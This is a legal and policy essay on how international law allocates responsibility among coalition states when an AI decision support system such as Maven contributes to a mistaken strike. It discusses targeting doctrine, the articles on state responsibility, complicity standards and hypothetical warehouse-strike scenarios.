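# Assigning responsibility when several countries share an AI-assisted targeting decision

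## How several countries come to share one targeting decision

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack and which weapon or other means to use against each target. Countries fighting as a coalition divide this work, and artificial intelligence now does part of it. One country may supply the AI model, another the drone footage that the model analyses, and a third the aircraft and the officer who orders the strike. If the strike kills the wrong people, all three contributed to it, and each can claim that another country made the mistake. Allocating responsibility means deciding which of them answers for the strike, to whom and with what consequences.

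The model state is the country that supplies the model, the sensor state supplies the data, and the operating state supplies the people and weapons that act on the output. One country can fill two of these roles. The software is a decision support system. It gathers and analyses data and recommends or ranks options, and a person decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, contrast it with an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has switched it on. A false output from a decision support system does harm only if a person believes and acts on it. In a coalition, that person may serve a different country from the people who built the model.

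Countries share the work because few can do all of it. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) predicted that alliances would split into AI "haves" and "have-nots", and that the haves might specialise in supplying AI to operations. NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo was a precedent, in which many members had few precision-guided weapons and a handful of allies carried out the campaign. NATO's manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), assumes that members divide the work. They may research targets for one another, prepare the target files or assess bomb damage, and the alliance depends on national tools to fix exact coordinates and estimate civilian harm. The number of targets adds to the pressure. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from the air-power centre JAPCC, judged the alliance unable to deal with hundreds of targets a day and argued that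 full digitisation, including AI, could raise its capacity more than tenfold without extra staff.

### The Maven Smart System and NATO's version of it

The Maven Smart System is the main American decision support system for targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Users see a map that combines drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the map drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each potential target in a video feed. The user can select a box, compare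 available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without changing systems. Users can also question large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in ordinary English and use them to search for patterns across thousands of detections.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in a US Army corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before. That averages one target every minute and a half, though researching each target took longer. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) attributes the tempo to decades of accumulated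 data. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said during the campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

The evidence on accuracy is much thinner. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour. The journalist Namir Shabibi disputes the wider claim that AI has made targeting more precise. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), he finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and in a companion piece, *Maven's dawn* (2026), he reaches the same conclusion about its early use in Somalia. A rise in deaths after the software arrived does not prove that the software caused it, because the campaigns also changed. Still, the advocates have published figures for speed and staffing but no comparable figures for mistakes.

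NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought an AI-enabled warfighting system, its own version of Maven. Approval for use on classified networks took a year, compared with up to 18 months for American networks, according to *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The system reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. This milestone certifies that the software works and meets the headquarters' requirements. The tests behind it included exercises, but it does not show how the system performs in a war. NATO's Maven can run any AI model, and those it supports so far include models from France's Mistral and America's Meta. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the data stay on NATO servers in NATO data centres. An officer from one member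 state can therefore use an American-built platform to read a French model's analysis of another country's imagery.

### The rules that every attack has to meet

International humanitarian law governs how wars are fought, and three of its rules apply directly to targeting. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian losses are excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

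"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available. A strike on the wrong building is not unlawful for that reason alone. But sincere belief is not a complete defence, because NATO's doctrine holds attackers to the facts they had and also to those "that they should reasonably have obtained". The rule does not specify how much an officer should reasonably obtain from an ally's classified model or from another ally's raw footage.

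Allies do not all read the rules the same way. Under the doctrine, an object normally dedicated to civilian use is presumed, in case of doubt, not to be contributing to military action. The United States entered a formal reservation to that provision because, in its view, the law contains no such presumption for people or objects. Two officers in one headquarters could therefore look at the same evidence about a doubtful building and start from different defaults.

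### From detection to damage assessment

The doctrine divides the targeting cycle into six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing which capabilities could be used against them, the commander's decision, carrying out the mission, and assessment. Staff work through the whole sequence for deliberate targets, which planners identify days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets found during the current operation, usually within 24 hours, and staff have to fit the same checks into the time left.

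A target begins as a detection. Software searches more footage than analysts could watch and flags what looks relevant, or compares one person's movements with those of known suspects. When American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria one night in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. Shabibi reports that the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and the survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Detecting the vehicle did not establish who was inside, so somebody had to judge that during the raid.

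Staff then check the evidence, a step militaries commonly call vetting. NATO's 2021 doctrine dropped the term because it treats vetting as a national responsibility, and it describes two checks of its own. In quality control, intelligence staff test the accuracy of the information behind the target. In validation, a board with operations, intelligence and legal staff confirms that attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals. Positive identification covers both the target's location and its function. An error in function is harder to see from the air, because the coordinates can be correct while the label is wrong. A decision support system assembles everything on file about a building and lets the user confirm or reject the machine's label. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation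 bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, can reduce the reviewer to a passive approver at this point.

If the target survives these checks, specialists prepare a collateral damage estimate, a standard calculation of the likely harm to civilians and civilian buildings. They start from the location and what stands near it, then vary the weapon, method and time of attack to reduce the expected harm. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. The countries that own a weapon usually keep the technical data on its effects, so one ally may have to rely on another's figures for the estimate. AI can help find people the analysts have missed. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a Palantir application that can scan reports and other unsorted material for signs of civilians at risk. The commander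 still decides whether the expected harm would be excessive.

Approval depends on rank and on the expected harm. NATO's governing council sets the permitted level of collateral damage for an operation, and commanders delegate parts of that authority down the chain. An officer who holds target engagement authority may approve attacks within those limits and must refer any others to a superior. Each country can also keep its own approving officer in the headquarters, who applies national limits and sends doubtful cases home. Software at this stage ranks the available weapons and can draft the orders. CSET found coalition staff tracking national restrictions in "enormous spreadsheets" and would like decision support systems to take over that job.

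During the strike, the crew and their controllers have to watch for signs that the situation has changed, and the software can keep tracking the target and updating its position. How much of the work is left to people depends on how the systems are connected. The term "decision support" no longer fits an arrangement like the one Tollast and colleagues describe, in which a drone investigates a satellite's detection and sends the coordinates to an artillery unit with no human involvement in between.

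In assessment, the last step of the cycle, staff estimate what the weapon did, whether the attack had the desired effect and what collateral damage followed. The doctrine also calls for a mechanism to track civilian casualties. AI can compare images from before and after the strike. If nobody discovers that a target was civilian, the strike may stay in the database as a success, and assessment results guide the next round of targets.

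### Ten deaths and three countries

In a hypothetical case, State A builds an AI model and lends it to a coalition. State B flies a drone over a town and feeds the imagery to the model, which marks a warehouse as a weapons store. An officer of State C approves a strike, and State C's aircraft carry it out. The building is actually a shelter, and the strike kills ten civilians.

No one in the story intended to harm civilians. The error could have entered, or slipped past somebody who might have caught it, at any of these hand-offs:

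1. From A's training data to the model. The examples may have come from another country, where weapons stores look different and people do not shelter in warehouses.
2. From A to the coalition. A may have tested the model and known that it did badly on large roofed buildings, without passing that on. Or it may have changed the model after the coalition tested it.
3. From B's drone to the model. The footage may have been blurred, days old or filmed only at night, when nobody was going in or out.
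4. From B's wider files to the shared system. B may have held other reports that mentioned families in the building and kept them back to protect a source.
5. From the model to the analyst. A tentative match can appear on the screen as a plain label, "weapons store", with no sign of how uncertain it is.
6. From the analyst to the target list. An aid agency may have given the shelter's address to one of the three governments, and the address may never have reached the coalition's no-strike list.
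7. From the target file to the damage estimate. A specialist who takes the building for a weapons store may assume that it is empty at night and recommend a night attack, exactly when the shelter is full.
8. From the file to C's officer. The officer may see a one-page summary with the doubts edited out, and may have no right to look at A's model or B's footage.
9. From C's officer to the aircrew, and back. Hours may pass between approval and attack. If B's drone is still overhead and its operator sees children in the yard, there has to be a channel for stopping C's aircraft.
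10. From the strike to the assessment. A holds the record of what the model did, B the footage and C the cockpit video, and none of them may be willing to hand its part to the other two.

These checks are not fully independent. If B's footage is the only evidence, the model's label, the analyst's review and the damage estimate all rely on it, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than any one of them alone. C's officer could reasonably feel reassured by that agreement without knowing that all three share a source.

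### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Asking who is responsible for the ten deaths runs together at least four questions, and they can have different answers.

State responsibility concerns whether country A, B or C breached international law through conduct that the law treats as its own, and what that country then owes. A country can be in breach even if no individual official committed a crime.

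Criminal guilt belongs to individuals. NATO doctrine makes people at every level, up to and including government, responsible for complying with the law. But to convict the officer who approved the strike, a court would need proof of that officer's own conduct and state of mind. The more people take part in the decision, the harder it becomes to find one who knew enough to be convicted.

Answerability is the duty to explain one's actions to someone with power over one's position, as a pilot must to a commander or a defence minister to parliament. People can lose their jobs over a strike that broke no law. They are answerable within their own country, so State C's parliament can summon its own minister but not the engineers in State A who trained the model.

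A duty to pay victims can follow from a breach of international law or from a court judgment under a country's own law. Governments also make ex gratia payments to victims, without admitting any legal duty to pay. Families may get neither kind of payment. In the Syrian case, the US military rejected Barakat's claim even though only one country was involved. It later opened a second review but never released the results.

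## What international law assigns to each state by default

If the partners have not agreed who answers for a mistake, the general rules of state responsibility apply. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the standard statement of these rules. The Commission is a group of independent experts who codify international law for the United Nations. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, but courts treat many of them as custom, the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice. In 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, accepted that the article on helping another state to break the law reflects custom.

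A state is responsible for conduct only if the conduct is attributable to it, meaning that it counts in law as the state's own, and breaches one of the state's international obligations. Harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement of fault, so whether carelessness, knowledge or intention matters depends on the particular obligation.

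For the warehouse strike, State C's conduct has to be assessed first. If its officer took every feasible precaution and reasonably mistook the shelter for a weapons store, C probably breached no obligation. In that case, A and B cannot be responsible for assisting a wrongful act, because there was none. They could be responsible only if they had breached obligations of their own.

### Whose act the strike was

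Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of that state, and armed forces are organs. C is therefore responsible for the conduct of the officer who approved the strike and the aircrew who carried it out. This holds even if the officer disobeyed instructions, because Article 7 covers organs that exceed their authority. It also holds whatever C's head of government knew, because the state counts as a single entity, as Milanovic (2021) explains in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*.

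Some lawyers think that AI changes nothing about attribution, but Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, is less sure. Attribution has always rested on something a person did or failed to do, and she doubts that an operator with no real capacity to assess a recommendation has done enough to meet that requirement. Where the operator's control over a decision support system is superficial, she would attribute the result to the state through the officials who chose to adopt and deploy the system. This worry seems stronger for a weapon that fires by itself. In this case, C's officer signs an order, which is an act however poor the information behind it, and C's commanders chose to let their officers rely on the model. The strike is therefore attributable to C on either basis.

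Article 6 can shift responsibility when one state lends an organ to another. If B places a drone crew at C's disposal, the crew's conduct is attributed to C while the crew exercises C's governmental authority. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on the articles, the crew must work under C's exclusive direction and control, so a crew that still takes orders from B does not qualify. Article 6 does not cover A's model, because software is not an organ and lending it is a form of assistance. If A also sends engineers who alter the model on A's instructions, their conduct remains attributable to A even if they work at C's headquarters.

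Under Article 17, a state that directs and controls another in committing a wrongful act is responsible for the act itself. The Commission used "control" to mean domination over the wrongful conduct, which goes well beyond oversight or influence. A recommendation on a screen does not amount to control if C's officer is free to reject it. Article 17 could apply if one of A's generals commanded C's aircraft and C had no practical way to refuse a mission.

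States can also commit a single act together. Boutin (2019), in *Shared Responsibility for Cyber Operations*, gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that American and Israeli agencies reportedly developed together to attack Iranian nuclear facilities. She argues that the operation was attributable to both countries, each of which would then be responsible for all of it. A combined cell in which officers from A, B and C build the target file and agree on the strike partly resembles this case. The Commission's test is whether the states acted jointly in the entire operation, and nobody has settled how much shared work that requires. A coalition in which C alone approves the attack probably does not meet this test.

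### Helping another state to break the law

Article 16 is the rule most likely to apply to the model state and the sensor state. A state that "aids or assists" another in a wrongful act is responsible if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances" and if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. The helper is responsible for its help while C remains responsible for the strike, which affects how much each may owe the victims.

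Almost any practical help can count as assistance. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016) gives examples including airbases, satellite phones and intelligence for locating drone targets. Political approval and mere encouragement do not count, and on the traditional view neither do omissions. On that view, if B shares its drone footage but withholds a report that families live in the warehouse, only sharing the footage is assistance. A lawyer acting against B could use the withheld report only as evidence of what B knew when it shared the footage.

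The help must also have made enough difference. The Commission's commentary requires a "significant" contribution in one paragraph but accepts in another that help might have contributed "only to a minor degree". Moynihan prefers the stricter wording, partly because the Commission repeated it ten years later in its articles on international organisations. The help need not have been essential. If A's model picked out the warehouse from thousands of buildings and the staff built the file around its label, the contribution was significant even if an analyst might eventually have noticed the same building. A model's contribution is much harder to judge when its output only matched the reports of two informants and a radio intercept.

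Finally, the obligation that C broke must also bind the helper. The two states' obligations must have the same content but can come from different treaties. Every state has to distinguish civilians from combatants, so this condition will seldom defeat a claim over an attack on a shelter. It could matter if a treaty obliges C to presume that a doubtful building is civilian and no such rule binds A. If C's only breach was to disregard that presumption, the same act would not have been wrongful for A, and A would not be responsible under Article 16.

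### Knowledge, intent and wilful blindness

Most of the argument about Article 16 concerns the helper's state of mind. The article mentions only knowledge, but the Commission wrote in the commentary that the helper must act "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act. Elsewhere it wrote that the relevant organ must have "intended" to facilitate the act, but it never defined intention.

Lawyers who think that knowledge is enough often argue that a government that sells weapons knowing the buyer will commit war crimes should not escape responsibility just because war crimes were not its purpose. They add that the articles received closer scrutiny than the commentary. They also argue that customary criminal law already punishes individuals who knowingly assist a crime, so it would be strange if the official who approved the sale was guilty of complicity but the state bore no responsibility.

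Those who require intent reply that states constantly cooperate with partners who have bad records, often for good reasons such as preventing terrorism. They argue that governments would hardly have accepted a rule that made so much of their conduct unlawful. They also doubt that criminal law is a good guide, because it protects a narrow set of interests, while Article 16 applies to every international obligation, including those in trade and investment treaties.

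Most governments have kept silent on the issue, and the ICJ did not settle it in its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment. The court held that an accomplice to genocide must at least act knowingly, but it did not decide whether anything more was necessary. It had no proof that the authorities in Belgrade, who supplied the Bosnian Serb forces, were clearly aware that those forces would commit genocide at Srebrenica, so it found that Serbia was not complicit. But it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, because the authorities knew or should have known of a serious risk. A state can therefore be responsible for breaching a duty to prevent even when it is not responsible under the rule on assistance.

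Milanovic argues that the two camps are closer than they appear. Many legal systems treat a result as intended if the person was practically certain that it would follow and went ahead anyway. He would read Article 16 the same way. The helper must be practically certain that its partner will commit the wrongful act and will use the help to do so, unless the helper's purpose is to facilitate the wrong. In that case, it is responsible even if it thought the wrong unlikely. He tests this on eight combinations of purpose and certainty, using the example of a state that shares intelligence with a partner who tortures a prisoner. He concedes that practical certainty has no clear threshold. If an official who is 95 per cent sure counts as knowing, it is hard to explain why one who is 90 or 75 per cent sure does not.

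Wilful blindness means taking care not to find out, but lawyers use the phrase for at least three different ideas. Some use it for an ordinary inference from the evidence that a state actually knew something. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, for example, the ICJ concluded that Albania must have known of a minefield in waters that it watched closely. Others use it to mean that a state should have known, and a group of scholars at the University of Amsterdam has proposed that standard for assistance. The Commission considered this standard and did not adopt it. Milanovic opposes it too, because it would oblige states to investigate their partners before almost any kind of cooperation. He would accept only the third, narrower meaning, in which officials deliberately avoid information that would have made them certain. An official who asks an ally not to send the error rates for a shared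 model, for fear of what they show, would come close to meeting it.

His reading is a persuasive compromise, but he is arguing for what the rule should mean and does not claim that states have adopted it. It also exposes a problem with applying Article 16 to AI-assisted mistakes. Most of the debate concerns partners who mean to do wrong, such as torturers, but C's officer believes the warehouse is a weapons store. A would be responsible only if it foresaw that C was going to attack civilians unlawfully, for example by skipping the checks that would have exposed the error. A supplier can rarely be certain of that before the first strike.

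A state's responsibility for assisting another state's violations is easier to prove when the violations recur. In Boutin's example, one state gives another a list of AI-generated targets for further verification, and the recipient attacks without adequate human approval. The supplier becomes responsible once it is aware of what the recipient is doing, for instance because targeting mistakes keep recurring. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, makes a similar case about American aid to Israel, arguing that official reports of violations involving AI gave the United States the necessary knowledge. Her evidence of intent is weaker, since it consists of a policy of supporting Israel's military operations as a whole. Milanovic would answer that a state cannot claim to be helping only the war effort once its partner's violations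 form a clear pattern. Even then, someone has to show that particular attacks were unlawful, and civilian deaths alone do not prove this.

### The duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions

In Common Article 1, which is identical in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. Everyone accepts that this obliges a government to control its own forces. One of the main disputes in the law of coalition warfare is whether it also obliges a government to do something about an ally's forces.

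Much of the dispute is over whether a state must take active steps against another's violations. Most lawyers accept at least that a state may not encourage or assist them. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the ICJ applied such a duty to the United States, which had produced a manual on psychological operations for the contra rebels. A minority of scholars reject even this duty and think that Common Article 1 concerns only a state's own side. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the leading commentaries on the Conventions, goes much further than the ICJ did and holds that states must also use their influence to prevent and stop violations by others.

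The ICRC recently restated its position in a new commentary on the Fourth Convention, which protects civilians, after five years of research and consultation (Henckaerts, 2025, *Protecting civilians in good faith*). The commentary describes both an internal and an external dimension to the duty, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary*. A commentary cannot bind governments that disagree with the ICRC's position, and Wentker (2022), in *Partnered Operations and the Positive Duties of Co-Parties*, collects statements from several that do. The US State Department's legal adviser said in 2016 that the United States did not share "this expansive interpretation", the Pentagon repeated the objection in 2019, and Australia has joined it. In a Canadian case, the government argued that the article did not apply at all to states outside the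 conflict, and the Federal Court agreed.

Wentker's proposal is narrower than the ICRC's. He argues that states fighting on the same side of an armed conflict owe duties concerning one another's conduct, even if uninvolved states do not. He derives these duties from Common Article 1 and from obligations that parties to a conflict already have, including the duty to take precautions. This suits shared targeting. If B's drone operator can see children in the yard, it would be odd if only the country whose aircraft carries the bomb had to take precautions. His argument does not settle who counts as a party. When the United States supplied intelligence and aerial refuelling to the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, its government lawyers never decided whether that support had made it a party to the conflict. A state that only lends software from another continent would have a better argument that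 it is not a party.

For the model and sensor states, the practical difference is what information they may withhold. They can meet a duty merely not to assist by ceasing to supply data or software. An active duty could require A to warn its partners about a known weakness in the model, and B to pass on the report about the families. Where partners have no agreement on disclosure, whether they must share such information therefore depends on an interpretation that some of the closest allies reject.

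The required state of mind may also be lower under humanitarian law than under Article 16. Milanovic suggests a sliding scale, in which near certainty would remain the standard for minor rules, such as a prisoner of war's right to take exercise. For serious violations, knowing of a substantial risk and going ahead would be enough, provided that the violation then happened and the help contributed to it. Boutin goes slightly further and thinks a "should have known" standard arguably applies. The drafting of the Arms Trade Treaty gives some support for a lower standard. The United States proposed to ban transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" certain crimes, but other states found the wording too narrow and replaced purpose with knowledge. No court has settled the standard for intelligence or software.

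### When NATO runs the system

The 2001 articles do not cover international organisations. If NATO staff operate the alliance's version of Maven and propose the target, the starting point is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations* (2011). Under these articles, when a state lends troops or another organ to an organisation, the organ's conduct is attributed to the organisation if the organisation exercises effective control over that conduct. The test is factual control of the particular act, so two acts by the same officer on the same day could be attributed differently, one to NATO and the other to the officer's own country.

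The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Behrami* (2007), which concerned the international presence in Kosovo. NATO had operational command of the military force there, but the court attributed the force's conduct to the United Nations because the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control". It declined to hear the complaints against the countries that had sent the troops. The Commission disagreed in its 2011 commentary, observing that operational control matters more than ultimate control because an authority at the top may have had no part in the act. That criticism seems right, and it is especially important for targeting, because a test of ultimate authority would move responsibility to the body furthest from the evidence.

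National courts have been more willing to hold the contributing country responsible. The Dutch Supreme Court did so in *Nuhanović* (2013), a case about the Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica. Boutin cites it as an example of a court holding a state responsible for conduct it allegedly shared with the United Nations, which was immune from suit. The organisation's involvement therefore need not remove the state's own responsibility.

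Owning the software does not determine who controlled a strike. If NATO officers validate the warehouse as a target on NATO servers and C's pilot then attacks it under C's national rules, the validation could be NATO's conduct and the attack C's. C probably keeps effective control over the attack if it can refuse the mission. This is less clear if C has handed over the power to order strikes and kept only a veto it has never used. It is also unclear who controls an analysis when a NATO officer runs the query, a contractor maintains the platform and a member state can withdraw the model. Member states remain subject to the law of responsibility when they work through NATO. As Moynihan notes, the 2011 articles include separate provisions on states connected with an organisation's conduct and on organisations that assist states.

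"Effective control" can also mean the ICJ's test, which Zigane discusses, for when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. The Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal preferred the looser test of overall control, which can be met if the state helped plan or coordinate the group's military actions. Both tests concern rebels and militias, so they do not decide whether a uniformed officer on loan to NATO is acting for NATO or for a member state.

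### Responsibility for building or buying a faulty model

The rules on assistance start from C's wrongful strike and work back to the supplier. Boutin argues for a more direct route, because developing or buying a military AI system is itself conduct of the state and some obligations apply at that stage. A state that breaches one of them is responsible before anyone has used the system, even if nobody is ever hurt.

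Boutin relies first on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to take measures to prevent violations by its own forces. She reads this as including a duty to design and train algorithms to comply with humanitarian law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons and new means or methods of warfare. She thinks this arguably covers decision support systems, although they are not weapons. She also cites human rights law, which adds duties to prevent abuse. If a system cannot be made to comply, the state must stop developing it or redesign it so that people do the part the machine cannot.

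According to Boutin, a state that acquires a system must test it and seek information from the supplier, and neither technical complexity nor secrecy excuses a failure to do so. "Wilful blindness is not an excuse", she writes. She uses the phrase more broadly than Milanovic would allow under Article 16, because she relies on a positive duty to inquire. The two positions are compatible, since C may have to investigate a model before relying on it even though A has no general duty to investigate C before helping it.

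The proposal is attractive because it can hold A responsible without proof that A knew what C would do, and C having acted reasonably does not by itself rule that out. It also fits how these systems fail, since a decision about training data may matter more than anything the officer does when using the system.

Boutin's account is less clear about what counts as faulty. Every image classifier makes errors, and humanitarian law sets no permitted error rate. A model that does badly on large roofed buildings could still be useful for finding tanks in open country, and its developer might meet every obligation by telling users to use it only for that. Boutin's strongest example is a state that continues to develop or adopt a system after finding that the system cannot comply with the law, but few systems will be that bad in every setting. Ordinarily, the breach would have to be careless testing,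 missing instructions or a decision to release the model for work it could not do. The law does not yet contain detailed standards for any of these, and Boutin calls for further work on testing and certification.

In a coalition, A may lend the model to C without ever using it. The undisputed part of Common Article 1 concerns A's own forces, so a claim that A should have made the model safe for C's officers comes closer to relying on the external duty that the United States and Australia resist. A could also argue that its legal review assessed the model for one use and that C chose another. C's duty to check what it acquires is firmer than any duty on A to make the model safe for C, because C is the state that attacks.

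Boutin concludes that AI leaves no "responsibility gap" as far as states are concerned. That is convincing for attribution, because some official always chose to build, buy or deploy the system, but less so for breach. A might test carefully, B might send good footage, C might check everything it reasonably could, and the ten people in the shelter could still die without any state having broken an obligation. Strict liability, under which a state pays for harm from a hazardous activity even if it took care, would cover such a case. Boutin discusses the idea and accepts that it would require new rules.

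### The warehouse strike in three versions

Suppose the coalition has no agreement on responsibility, NATO is not involved, and A, B and C are all bound by the basic rules on distinction and precautions. In each version, C's officer approves the strike and ten civilians die.

State A's testers found that the model often labels crowded shelters as weapons stores. State A lent the model to the coalition anyway and told nobody about the fault.

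C's responsibility depends on what evidence its officer had besides the model's label. If there was almost none, C probably failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and it may also have failed to test the model before relying on it. A's concealment does not cancel those duties. But if C tested the model reasonably, missed the fault and then found apparently independent support for the label, it may not have breached any obligation.

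The claim against A therefore becomes weaker the better A hid the fault, which is an uncomfortable result. A well-hidden fault makes C's mistake more reasonable, and Article 16 applies only if C committed a wrongful act. Boutin's route would then be the better one, since A released a system for a use in which it knew the system could not reliably distinguish civilians from military targets. A might also have directly breached the duty to take precautions if its own officers helped plan the attack.

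If C did break the law, A's responsibility under Article 16 depends partly on what A knew. A could not have known about this particular warehouse, but it might have known that a mistake somewhere was almost inevitable. Suppose that 2 per cent of the buildings the coalition attacks on the model's advice are really shelters. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 200 attacks is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. Milanovic observes that even a criminal accomplice need not foresee the time and place of the offence. But the calculation predicts only mistaken attacks, and A would also have to be nearly certain that C's checks would be unlawfully poor. The claim against A would be easier if humanitarian law imposed a risk-based rule and a careless attack counted as a serious violation, but both points are unsettled.

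There may also be a dispute about who in A knew of the fault. The testers had the results, but the official who lent the model may never have seen them. An official's knowledge can count as the state's regardless of rank. Still, Milanovic looks mainly to the people who decide on the assistance or provide it, and he recognises that agencies of one state may fail to share what they know. If the official deliberately avoided the test report, that is wilful blindness even under his narrow definition. An honest failure to pass the report on is harder to fit within Article 16. B, which supplied accurate footage and knew nothing of the fault, has no evident responsibility.

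B's footage of crates going into the warehouse was three weeks old, and B had marked the date in the file. The families moved in after it was filmed.

B has a strong defence. Its assistance may well have contributed to the strike, but B was open about the limits of that assistance and had no reason to expect that C would attack without looking again. The defence would be weaker if B had withheld recent footage of the families, or had watched C ignore the dates on earlier files. In the second case, Boutin's point about recurring mistakes applies, and each further delivery becomes harder to defend.

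C's responsibility depends largely on whether it could have looked at the target again before the attack. C would have little excuse for relying on three-week-old pictures of a fixed building if the attack could wait until morning and a drone was available. If the coalition believed that fighters were about to move the weapons, less checking may have been feasible. The fact that C's officer never saw the date is not enough to excuse C, because the date was in a file that C's forces had received and they could reasonably have obtained it.

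A may be involved through its software, if its model took in the dated footage and displayed a label without the date. If A designed the display that way, it contributed to the mistake, but a poor interface does not prove that A knew of an unlawful attack. C accepted the display for operational use and could have tested whether it kept the dates. The law has no formula for dividing blame between A and C in this situation.

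**C ignored a warning.** Twenty minutes before the strike, B's drone operator reported children in the yard. C's officer received the report but let the strike go ahead without another check.

C's responsibility is clearest here. The duty to take precautions continues until the weapon is released. Because the report was specific, recent and came from a sensor over the building, C had to at least pause and look, unless it had a strong reason why it could not. The strike is still C's act even if the officer broke C's orders by carrying on. C's responsibility would be more debatable if the message had been vaguer, such as "possible civilians in the area", because the presence of civilians near a real weapons store does not automatically make an attack on it unlawful.

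B's warning gives it only limited protection. If B stopped supporting the strike when C carried on, it is hard to identify any unlawful help that B gave with the necessary knowledge. If B's drone kept updating the aircraft's aim point, B was helping with an attack that its own operator had just reported as a danger to children. This is the closest a sensor state comes to responsibility under Article 16 in any of the three versions. On Wentker's view, B may also have had to do more than send one message, such as call C's commander. Governments that reject positive duties towards partners would say that B only had to stop its own help.

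A is not responsible for the strike merely because its model suggested the target. That could change if A's engineers had also received the warning and had kept the target active in the system. They would then have known what B knew, and it would matter whether leaving the label on the screen was assistance or only an omission. Omissions have traditionally not counted as assistance, which favours A, but that rule fits poorly with software that recommends the target again every time the screen refreshes.

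## Agreeing in advance whose limits apply

Before an operation begins, A, B and C can agree on whose limits govern a strike, who may refuse to take part and who has to keep the records. Their agreement cannot cancel the duties they owe to other countries or to the families in the warehouse. Coalitions have made such arrangements for decades, but they designed them for staffs who read each target file and had time to phone their governments.

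### Why allies set different limits

Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, argues that differences in the treaties allies have signed explain only part of the problem. Goddard counted 21 NATO members that had joined four treaties the United States had not: the two Additional Protocols of 1977 and the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Customary international law nevertheless binds all the allies to many of the same rules.

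Differences in interpretation cause more trouble. The United States treats objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, including some economic targets, as military objectives, while many of its allies regard the same objects as civilian. Officers who agree on a legal test can still apply it differently, especially when weighing military advantage against civilian harm. Governments also face different consequences if they are wrong. The European Court of Human Rights can issue a binding judgment against a European ally, but the UN Human Rights Committee's findings do not bind the United States, which therefore has less reason to leave a margin for error.

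National policies on AI also differ. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, Australia's coalition partners use three formulas for human judgement, all based on the same law. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) contrasts Germany and the United States. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control. American policy permits them subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that official guidance describes as deliberately flexible. These policies concern autonomous weapons, but a government that is strict about such weapons may well want more human checking of decision support systems too.

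### Caveats and red cards

A coalition could require all members to follow the strictest rule that any of them holds. In principle, every member would then consider every attack lawful, but members would have to give up some attacks for which the objecting state would bear no responsibility. Alternatively, each member could follow its own rules, which makes it harder for commanders to predict what a given unit will do. Goddard finds that coalitions usually choose something in between, and that common rules become more useful as forces integrate more closely; sharing one targeting system is a close form of integration.

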